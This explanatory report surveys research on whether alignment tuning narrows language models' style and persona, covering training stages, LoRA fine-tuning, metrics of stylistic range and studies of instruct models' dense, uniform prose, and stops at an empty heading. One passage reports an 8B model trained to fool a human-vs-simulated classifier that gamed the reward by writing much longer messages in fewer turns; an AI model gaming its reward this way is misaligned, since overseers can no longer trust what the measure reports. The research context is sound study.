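# Does alignment tuning narrow a language model's style and persona, and does domain fine-tuning restore them in small models?

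## What does alignment tuning do to a language model, and what are style and persona?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to produce a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court ruling or an argument on a football forum in roughly the manner of the original. Few people use base models directly. Developers train them further, in a step called alignment tuning, to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This produces an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots.

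Many researchers have found that instruct models also write in similar ways, with a polite, even tone and little slang or anger. Does alignment tuning cause this, how deep does the change go, and does further training on text from one setting (domain fine-tuning) undo it in small models? These questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

Suppose a friend writes, "worst day. boss tore into me in front of the whole team. what do i even do now". The replies below are invented to illustrate the kind of difference meant here.

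A base model treats the message as the start of a document and continues it. It might produce "i just sat there like an idiot. then he cc'd HR. anyone else had this??" This matches the voice of the message but doesn't answer its question. On another try, the model might produce a sympathetic reply from a stranger, an advice column or an insult.

An instruct model might answer with sensible advice in the impersonal style of a leaflet: "I'm sorry to hear you had such a difficult day. Being criticized in front of colleagues can be upsetting. Avoid responding to your manager while emotions are high, and consider requesting a private conversation."

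A model fine-tuned on casual chat might give much the same advice but sound like a friend: "in front of EVERYONE? what a jerk. ok do not email him tonight. eat something, then tell me exactly what he said".

### The training stages

The fullest public account of how developers get from the first kind of model to the second comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; "7B" means 7 billion of them.)

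In pretraining, the first stage, the Olmo 3 base models trained only to predict the next token, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text including web pages, academic PDFs and code. The team repeated higher-quality documents more often, but training otherwise treats a rude post and a polite one the same way. In a shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, the team deliberately mixed in instructions with answers to prepare the model for later training. A modern base model has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text, so comparing it with its instruct version may understate how such text affects a model's style.

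The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the recipe for an older 1B model, in which only the assistant's words count towards the training signal, so the model practises writing as the assistant and never as the user. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage. About 302,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 110,000 concerned safety. The team replaced existing answers from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so some of the prose Olmo 3 learned to imitate was written by another company's assistant.

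This imitation affects style because it carries over habits that nobody chose. *PersonaFactory* (2026) compares Llama and Apertus models after fine-tuning on conversations that differed only in the assistant's side. When the teacher model had written its answers without instructions about style, the fine-tuned models picked up its defaults. Their replies were two to two and a half times longer, about three quarters of them had headers, and their style varied least. The comparison used only one training run per condition.

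Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 Instruct used DPO on about 260,000 prompts, with very little human judging. In many pairs, the answer marked as better is the one from a 32B model and the other is from a 0.6B model; in others, a GPT model judges the answers. Both ways of choosing the better answer unintentionally favoured long ones, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat pairs.

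The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the ones that pass more likely. The program compares mathematical results with known answers and runs tests on code. These checks don't measure tone. But roughly 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct are general chat, where a 32B language model scores each answer between 0 and 1, so judgments of taste again influence training.

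Balancing the chat prompts can also affect persona. WildChat contains a lot of role-play, and in one intermediate set of about 58,000 samples, a video-game character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times. To balance the data, the team limited each character to ten appearances. This is reasonable, but it also removes most of the examples of role-play with popular characters.

### Style, register, dialect and persona

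Style is everything about a text that can vary while the content stays the same, such as word choice, sentence length, punctuation and layout. Both invented answers above tell the friend not to write to the boss while upset, but "Avoid responding to your manager while emotions are high" and "do not email him tonight" differ in style.

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, so a text message and a complaint to the bank usually differ in register. Dialect is the variety of a region or community, with its own grammar and vocabulary, such as Scots or African American English. It depends more on the speaker than on the situation. Someone can write formally or casually in Scots, so a model could lose either the dialect or the casual register and keep the other. Slang is informal vocabulary that marks a group or a generation, and it tends to date quickly. Emotional register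 means which feelings a text expresses, and how strongly. It can vary without a change in formality, since a casual message can be furious or mildly regretful.

A persona is a character or kind of speaker that a model takes on, including its style, traits, opinions and conduct. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, lists three ways to set one, in order of increasing effect and effort. A user can ask for it in the prompt, or a developer can steer the model by altering its internal activity while it runs, or train the persona in. Lambert's example shows why voice and conduct need separate attention. Researchers trained sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions of one 8B instruct model, then asked each version and the original where to buy steroids. The original declined in five words. Every other version also declined, each in its own voice, and the sarcastic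 one included a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger. That result would suit a shop that wants a cheerful assistant, but not a novelist who wants a convincing crook.

### Fine-tuning, and why small models

Domain fine-tuning is ordinary SFT on text from one setting, such as patients' speech or social media posts. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The cheaper and more common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction made of two thin ones:

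$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, less than 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards restores that model. On the 175B model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can keep one model and store each persona as a small add-on.

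Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold, which is unlikely to happen with a game character's lines. It also did worse when the experimenters applied it only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper had done.

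LoRA may even have an advantage where variety matters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) counted the distinct outputs among 50 generated for each prompt. The fully fine-tuned model produced fewer than the base model, and the LoRA model fell in between. The count is rough because it treats a trivial change of format as a new output. LoRA also tends to preserve more of the model's earlier abilities. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found this in RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, even when both methods learned the new task equally well, but at high learning rates LoRA forgot more.

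There is no agreed line between small and large models. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites one survey that counts models up to about 30B parameters as small and another that stops at 5B. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, counts most models under 10B as small because they run on ordinary consumer devices. Here, "small" means up to about 9B.

Cost is the obvious reason to fine-tune small models. According to the position paper, running a 7B model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running a 70B to 175B one, and fine-tuning it takes a few hours on a graphics processor (GPU). *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (Akhmetzhanov and Park, 2026) puts the limit for full fine-tuning on one consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory at about 2B parameters. Training a 1.1B model to classify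 the sentiment of film reviews took 22.9 gigabytes with full fine-tuning, 16.5 with LoRA, and 4.2 with QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights. Accuracy was about 95% with all three methods. Classifying reviews is much easier than learning a voice, so only the hardware figures apply here.

The other reason is privacy, since a clinic can't freely send an outside company the text that would teach a model how patients talk. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns a dental hygiene coach, argues for running models on a clinic's own machines for this reason. Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, though. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that logs, poorly secured disks and telemetry can still leak data.

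### A changed default or a lost ability

The common story about alignment tuning and style contains three claims:

- Alignment tuning changes the default style, meaning what a model writes when nobody mentions style.
- It removes the ability to write otherwise.
- Domain fine-tuning brings that ability back.

Any of these can be false while another is true. An instruct model might write formal prose by default but still write perfect slang when asked. Alignment tuning would then have changed the model's default style without removing the ability, and fine-tuning would be a convenient way to set a new default. Or the model might have lost the ability, and fine-tuning on a few thousand posts might restore only the surface features of the style.

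Researchers can show fairly easily that tuning changed a model's default behavior by giving the base model and its instruct version the same ordinary prompts and comparing many outputs. Showing that tuning removed an ability is much harder, because a model's failure to display the ability is weak evidence unless researchers have tried hard to elicit it. An instruct model that stays stiff when told to be casual may have no casual style left, or the instruction may be a weak way to elicit it.

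In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, for example, Marquardt and Brule (2025) wanted a conversational tone from a 1B instruct model. LoRA fine-tuning produced it more reliably than a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), even with only 100 training examples. That seems far too few to teach a model how people talk, so the model could probably already do it, and the prompt didn't reliably bring it out. Steering results also suggest that models already have styles that can be brought out. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), changes to a model's internal representations produced eight styles, several of them emotional tones, without fine-tuning for each one.

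*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts this idea in general form as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with users. The team fine-tuned a 65B base model on 1,000 examples, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The examples were designed to share a uniform assistant style. The team filtered out short or first-person answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and picked Reddit answers by hand because the popular ones tended to be jokes or trolling. So a thousand examples can give a model a narrow default style. The team also tried the model on a request for stand-up comedy, but they graded how well an answer met the prompt, so the results don't show how much of the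 base model's range survived.

Critics of the hypothesis have shown that on many tasks performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning data, which sits badly with the idea that the ability was there all along. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, recast the dispute as a matter of degree. They ask how much information one must add to a model, whether as a prompt, as training examples or as extra weights, before it reaches a given score on a task. In symbols, the complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that gets there with the model's help:

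$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Across models of 3B to 32B parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. Base models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best score, but far shorter programs were enough after alignment tuning.

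The measure suits style well. If one line of prompt gets good slang out of an instruct model, the ability is intact, but if the model needs far more added information than its base model does, it has lost something, even if enough training would bring it back. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so how much added information slang or anger would need is still unknown. An ability can also survive inside a model without reaching the output. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces a decline after alignment tuning to the way models read out what they still represent about a text, although in some models the information at the point of answering had also faded.

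*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) argues that models learn to follow persona prompts during instruction tuning. It reports that expert personas help with writing and role-play but lower scores on a knowledge test, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Even so, telling a base model to talk like a pirate is a poor test of whether it can. A fair test gives it some pirate talk to continue, while an instruct model should get both the instruction and the examples.

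A model that writes better slang after fine-tuning on slang may have recovered a lost ability, or it may have learned the style from scratch. To help distinguish the two, researchers can fine-tune the base model on the same text and check whether it needs less of it to reach the same level. They also need to test the model's range. If a model used to answer everyone impersonally and now answers everyone casually, even someone drafting a letter to a court, its default style has changed but its range may be no wider than before.

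## How can stylistic range and persona fidelity be measured?

To tell whether a model's range has narrowed, researchers need a number for range, and studies use very different ones. Most of these numbers measure one of four quantities:

- variation within one text, such as a story that moves from calm narration to a shouting match
- variation across texts, such as a hundred replies that don't all sound alike
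- distance from human writing, or how far a model's texts as a group differ from people's
- match to a particular person, or whether the text a model writes for Anna sounds like Anna

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose 100 people each write a message: 60 write neutrally, 25 casually and 15 in slang. Two models then write a message on behalf of each person. Model A writes neutrally for everyone. Model B writes 60 neutral, 25 casual and 15 slang messages, but gives people the wrong style as often as possible. It still gets 20 people right, because it has 60 neutral messages and only 40 people don't write neutrally. Assume that messages in the same style are otherwise alike.

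| Measure | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within a message | same | same | same |
| Chance that two messages differ in style | 56% | 0% | 56% |
| Messages that must change style to restore the human split | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Best accuracy at telling the model's messages from people's | – | 70% | 50% (chance) |
| People whose style appears somewhere in the output | 100 | 60 | 100 |
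| People who get their own style | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Variation within a message doesn't distinguish the models. Measures of variety and distance make Model B look perfect, while the match score favours Model A, which matched 60 people without adapting to any of them. Assigning the styles at random would match about 45 people, so a match score means little unless it is compared with the scores of trivial strategies like these.

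### Counting grammar and words

The linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 method counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns, and groups those that tend to occur together into six dimensions. One dimension runs from involved, conversational writing to informational writing, and another runs from narrative to non-narrative. Unlike most of these measures, the method gives results that are easy to interpret.

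Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of a human text and compared each continuation with the real one. Their score for dimension $d$ is

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}(i_d)}$$

where $\overline{\Delta v_d}$ is the average difference between the real and the generated continuation, and $\mathrm{SE}(i_d)$ is the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human text. The denominator matters because people drift too: the second halves of the English texts were on average 1.5 points less involved than the first. But a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. A score of 40 therefore means that the shift is 40 standard errors from zero, and not that it is 40 times as large as ordinary human drift.

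Averages can also hide a loss of range. If a model makes chatty texts stiffer and stiff texts chattier, the differences can average out to zero even though all the texts have moved to the middle. Plotting each text separately helps reveal this. When Milička and colleagues did so for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 405B, a group of its continuations sat at almost the same point, however different the originals were.

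Lexical diversity is simpler to measure. The crudest measure divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words, but this ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of distinct word sequences by the number expected from random draws.

Varied words don't guarantee varied texts, though. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B. On story prompts, word variety (EAD) rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the version tuned to reason before answering, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model told more similar stories in more varied words, so anyone who measured only word variety would have concluded that tuning widened its range.

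Diversity of style has to be measured separately from diversity of meaning. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between two essays in meaning was almost identical for people (0.825) and models (0.824), but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models.

### Style as a position in space

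Those style distances come from a style embedding, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts in similar styles get similar numbers. If the training examples differ in topic as well as style, the embedding partly measures topic, and a language model that writes about 100 subjects in one voice looks stylistically versatile. *StyleDistance* (2024) reduces this problem by training on artificial examples that hold the content steady while varying 40 features of style.

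Once texts have positions, researchers can compare two whole collections. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does so with a similarity score $k$, which is 1 for two identical styles and falls towards 0 as they diverge:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(h,h')} + \overline{k(m,m')} - 2\,\overline{k(h,m)}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of human texts, pairs of model texts, and mixed pairs. The result is zero when human and model texts resemble each other as much as texts within each group do. In the example, setting $k$ to 1 for two texts in the same style and 0 otherwise gives about 0.24 for Model A and roughly zero for Model B.

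Telling whether a model's style is narrower than people's, broader, or just different requires the variance across texts as well as MMD. This variance is the average squared distance of the texts from their common centre, usually divided by the same figure for people. Model A gets 0 and Model B gets 1. A model that wrote in three styles no human uses could also get 1, so the two measures should be used together.

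*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for OLMo 32B models that continued human stories. It averages the positions of all the sentences in a continuation before computing the variance, so a story that alternates between formal prose and slang can end up in the same place as one that is mildly informal throughout. Variation within a text therefore needs its own measure. For subject matter, the paper measures the size of the jump in meaning from each sentence to the next, then divides the standard deviation of those jumps by their mean.

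### Perplexity and classifiers

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

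This example treats style as a single choice and assumes that each invented model puts 98% probability on the style it would write and 1% on each of the others. On the people's real messages, Model A's perplexity is 6.4 and Model B's is 40. A model that gave everyone the overall split of 60%, 25% and 15% would get 2.6. Perplexity separates Models A and B sharply, but it also penalises confident errors. Model A picks the right style for 60 people and still does much worse than the model that uses no information about individuals.

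This matters for aligned models because they tend to be confident. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with RLHF put nearly all the probability for the next token on a single option, more so than base models. Perplexity also mixes style with content, and a model may predict slang well without ever writing any.

Researchers test what a model writes by training a classifier to tell it from human text and reporting the accuracy, where 50% is chance. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), accuracy never fell below 85% on social media replies. But a classifier can rely on a single difference, which may have little to do with voice. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell real chatbot users from simulated ones. When the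 transcripts included the chatbot's side, the classifier separated them perfectly, because the real and simulated users had talked to different chatbots.

How much a model's text appears to differ from human text also depends on the detector. *When Detection Fails* (2025) uses a language model's predictions to detect machine-written text, and reports how often the score ranks a human and a machine text correctly. For text from Llama 3 8B, that figure was 0.97 when the same model was the detector and 0.86 when the older GPT-2 was. For a version fine-tuned to write social media posts, the figures were 0.73 and 0.63, so fine-tuning made the text harder to detect in both cases.

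A classifier becomes less useful as a measure once a model trains against it. Gul and colleagues rewarded an 8B model for fooling a fixed classifier, and within 75 training steps it had maximised the reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They then retrained the classifier every 25 steps. Their final evaluation used three detectors but had a lenient pass rule, under which a conversation only had to fool one of them.

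A classifier given only the messages can't distinguish Model B's messages from those written by people. If it also had information about how each person normally writes, it could reach 90% accuracy on Model B and 70% on Model A.

### Match to a person or a persona

Researchers can build a profile from a real writer's past texts and measure how far a new text falls from it. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in features that vary a lot across the writer's texts. Other texts by the same writers came closest to their profiles, and imitations written after five examples came closer than those written without any. One drawback is that a writer with a wide range is easier to match, because more texts fall within their usual variation.

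In practice, how well a model imitates individual authors can be related to how far its writing is from human writing. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) maps reviews by people and six large models. Models whose reviews lie further from the human ones generally imitated individual authors worse. The maps reduce many dimensions to two, so their exact distances deserve little weight.

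An invented persona has no past texts to compare against, so many studies ask a language model to judge whether the output fits the description. These judges are convenient but unreliable. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the best judge recognised the role being played about 69% of the time, compared with 91% for people. Judges are usually instruct models themselves, so they may also share the habits being tested. Gul and colleagues found that training a model on a judge's scores didn't reliably make its messages more realistic.

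Konnelly and colleagues replaced the judge with two statistics. They defined each of eight customer personas by how often it should use features such as hedging, politeness and capital letters. The first statistic compares short letter sequences to measure how often two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas, with 0.5 as chance. The second uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, to check whether the personas that should hedge most actually do. A simulator that consistently swapped the anxious and angry customers' voices would score very well on the first, and only the second would show the mistake.

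Bad writing can score well on both counts. Some models met their targets by starting sentences with "um" or repeatedly saying thank you, so their personas matched the descriptions but sounded unnatural. Personas were also easier to tell apart in longer conversations (correlation 0.79), so a talkative model may seem better at playing characters than it is.

### Coverage of a population

Someone who simulates a whole population needs to know whether the personas together are as varied as real people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave 1,144 personas a 44-question personality test and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. They tested eight instruct models, mostly between 4B and 32B. Their coverage score is

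$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{dist}(x_j, X_g) \le r_k(x_j)\right]$$

Each of the $N_h$ real people $x_j$ is the centre of a sphere whose radius $r_k(x_j)$ is the distance to that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one of the simulated personas $X_g$.

One persona can cover many spheres, so a model that wrote 98 neutral messages, one casual message and one slang message would cover all 100 people in the example. Xiao and colleagues therefore also measure whether the personas cluster together and how many independent dimensions they vary along. Qwen3-4B covered 80% of the human spheres, more than any other model, but its personas varied along only about half as many dimensions as people did (7.3 against 14.4).

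The same study shows why a high fidelity score can mislead. The team measured fidelity as the correlation between a persona's assigned trait level and its test answers. Every model that scored above 0.9 produced caricatures, with a gap of more than six standard deviations between "high" and "low" personas. Psychologists call a gap of two "huge". Variety can mislead too, because it may not reflect differences between personas. When the role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her wrote self-introductions, 83% of the variation in their language was between repeated attempts at the same persona.

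### Why human text is a needed reference

More variation isn't always better. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the OLMo 32B base model in Li and colleagues' study had six times the stylistic variance of the human authors. Compared with that base model, a tuned model that matched the human variance would seem to have lost five sixths of its range. Other base models start out too narrow. The Llama 3.1 8B base model, the smallest in the study, had 0.39 times the human variance.

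The choice of human writers for comparison matters just as much. The final OLMo instruct model's MMD² from human style was 0.52 on the *New Yorker* stories but 0.02 on stories from an amateur website. A researcher using only one of these collections would have judged the model's style either far from human style or almost indistinguishable from it, depending on the collection.

### Comparing base and instruct models fairly

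Text length is one confound in measuring stylistic range. The OLMo base model's continuations averaged six sentences, while the final instruct model's averaged 42. Averages over fewer sentences are noisier, which makes short texts look more different from one another. When Li and colleagues compared texts at an equal length of eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from six times the human level to 2.5 times.

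The prompt can be a large confound when comparing base and instruct models. The base models that Milička and colleagues tested needed no instruction, but the instruct models tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it unless told to continue in the same style. Most comparisons therefore change both the model and the prompt. Li and colleagues checked the prompt's effect by giving the OLMo base model the same instruction as plain text. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone reduced the base model's variance from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. The final instruct model's variance was 0.37 times the human level, so most of the apparent loss on this set came from the prompt. The instruction made little difference on the two other story collections.

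Instruct models also normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that the template makes their output less diverse than a plain prompt does. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 14 models asked with the template for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also offered a mirror, an architect and a currency. In *The Price of Format* (2025), a 3B Llama model asked to be creative inside the template still gave less diverse output on most tasks than it did with a minimal prompt. Tests with the template therefore show a model's default style, while tests without it are better evidence of what the model can still do.

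Sampling settings also affect how varied a model's style appears. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options, and top-p sampling drops the least likely ones. Suppose a model has learned the human split of 60/25/15 exactly and, for simplicity, picks a style in one step. At a temperature of 0.6, it would write neutrally 75% of the time, casually 17.5% and in slang 7.5%. Adding a top-p of 0.9 would remove the slang. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This makes the comparison even but probably understates the base model's usual variety. Average style seems less sensitive to temperature. Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference between temperatures of 0 and 1 on Biber's dimensions.

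Comparing base and instruct models is even harder when the test uses persona descriptions. Xiao and colleagues left base models out because they can't reliably follow such descriptions. Fine-tuning both versions on the same text avoids this problem, and it can change which version does better. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity on messages from real chatbot users. Without a description of what the user wanted, an 8B Llama instruct model predicted the messages better than its base version, with a perplexity of 26 compared with 98. After both were fine-tuned on such messages, the one that started as the base model predicted them better.

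## Do aligned models write more formal and more uniform prose?

When a model continues a human text, genre and topic stay roughly the same, so most of what differs is style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) had models continue 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They tested base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, two instruct models of undisclosed size.

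### A denser grammar

The instruct models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o put two in one sentence about wrestling: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The instruct models also used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at one and a half to two times the human rate. Both features make prose denser, which suits a journal article, but the models also wrote this way when they were supposed to match informal speech. The Llama base models used both features at rates closer to the human ones.

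"Formal" describes this style only roughly. Academic prose often uses passives that don't say who acted, as in "the samples were heated", but GPT-4o used them at about half the human rate. Its vocabulary was closer to overwritten fiction than to academic prose. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Llama 3 8B Instruct used "unease" 101 times as often as people and "palpable" 48 times as often, though such words appeared in a much smaller share of its texts. The 8B base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating text, but their word choice is otherwise fairly close to people's.

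Model size made little difference to style. When Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the author of a text, it misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model, such as Llama 3 8B and 70B, so findings from larger models probably apply to small ones, at least within a family. A simpler classifier, which ignored combinations of features, distinguished most instruct models' texts from human ones with roughly 93% to 98% accuracy. Its accuracy was only about 75% for base models, which also write differently from people, but more subtly.

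Milička and colleagues also found that base models did best, though none of theirs is known to be small. Of the 16 models they examined, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human originals in English. On average, it differed from them about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. The team chose it because it predates the use of chatbot text as training data. Most of the other models wrote more informational prose than the human originals and used more explicit reference, which means naming things in full ("the table in the kitchen") instead of relying on context ("over there"). The models differed much less from the originals in how narrative their texts were.

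The prompt may explain part of the gap, since only the instruct models received an instruction. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in a style closer to GPT-4's than to its own under a short instruction. Some of what users see as a chatbot's default style therefore comes from its developer's instructions and can be changed without further training.

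*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of base and instruct models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on matched prompts. The models continued scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news, and the comparison included only continuations within 20% of the human text's length. In all five genres, the base models' text shared longer word sequences with a large collection of pre-2023 writing than the instruct models' text did. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the instruct models' texts as machine-written, compared with 9.2% of the base models'.

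That gap is very large, but it doesn't directly measure distance from human style. Detectors are probably trained mostly on chatbot output, so they may fail to recognise a base model's text as machine-written. The result for word sequences avoids this problem, although a base model can also score well by repeating phrases from its training data.

Newer instruct models still use dense grammar. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models of 8B to 70B, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The prompts described a situation, such as a conversation's participants and topic, but contained no human text to continue. The models used more participial clauses and nominalizations than people did in conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, news and fiction, except for Qwen 3 in fiction. The 8B and 32B Qwen models were closer to human writing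 than the 70B models were in three of the five registers.

Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, but it brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to human fiction and news, so that model could evidently write more like a human than it did by default. Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, so their results show that the habits have lasted but not what causes them.

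Prose written with language models is also more impersonal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when the model only had to make minimal edits to existing essays, it cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

### Fewer short sentences and less variety

A dense style could still vary a great deal from one text to the next. To measure variety in grammar, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words. They compared base models from 2023 with newer instruct models. The difference in sentence length is striking:

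| Writer | Average sentence (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 22 | 32–33% | 12–13% |
| Base models, 7B to 65B | 18–19 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Instruct models, 7B to 72B, and GPT-4o | 26–30 | 1–4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, 2023 base version | 18 | 38% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, instruct version | 26 | 4% | 2% |

The instruct models wrote long but regular sentences of 31 to 35 tokens. A program that analyses grammar took 8 to 10 seconds to process one, compared with 13 seconds for a journalist's sentence.

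The team measured variety with the Shannon index, which ecologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly they are spread:

$$H' = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all grammatical constructions of type $i$. Journalists scored highest, then the base models, then the instruct models. The team also measured the variety of word types, which it defined by grammatical behaviour (a verb that takes a "that" clause is one type). But on this measure, the base models were more varied than the journalists. The instruct models were less varied than the base models, especially in punctuation.

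The two groups differed in more than alignment tuning. The newer models had different training data, and their prompt, which called for several sentences from a professional journalist, would discourage fragments. The two Mistral models are the closest to a matched pair. Their figures rule out size as the explanation for the missing short sentences, but not the prompt.

Other studies also find less variety, with exceptions. Nieth and colleagues found that the features varied less across the models' texts than across people's in four of the five registers, but more in conversation. Li and colleagues checked their result for stories using simple counts such as comma rate and word length. On these counts, the final OLMo 32B instruct model had 0.73 times the human variance.

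The prompt can also determine whether a model adapts to a register at all. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, asked GPT-3.5 for college essays and Wikipedia entries. With one prompt, its essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main dimension of style, although human essays and entries differed clearly on it. With another prompt, GPT-3.5 varied its style, but less than people did.

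Models can each write uniform prose and still sound different from one another. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), three current models used as detectors distinguished the writing of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models almost perfectly. They described GPT's texts as hedged and aphoristic, Claude's as drily witty, and Gemini's as full of clichés and strings of adjectives. Someone who uses only one chatbot may therefore see less variety than a researcher who samples several.

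### How a control can reverse the result

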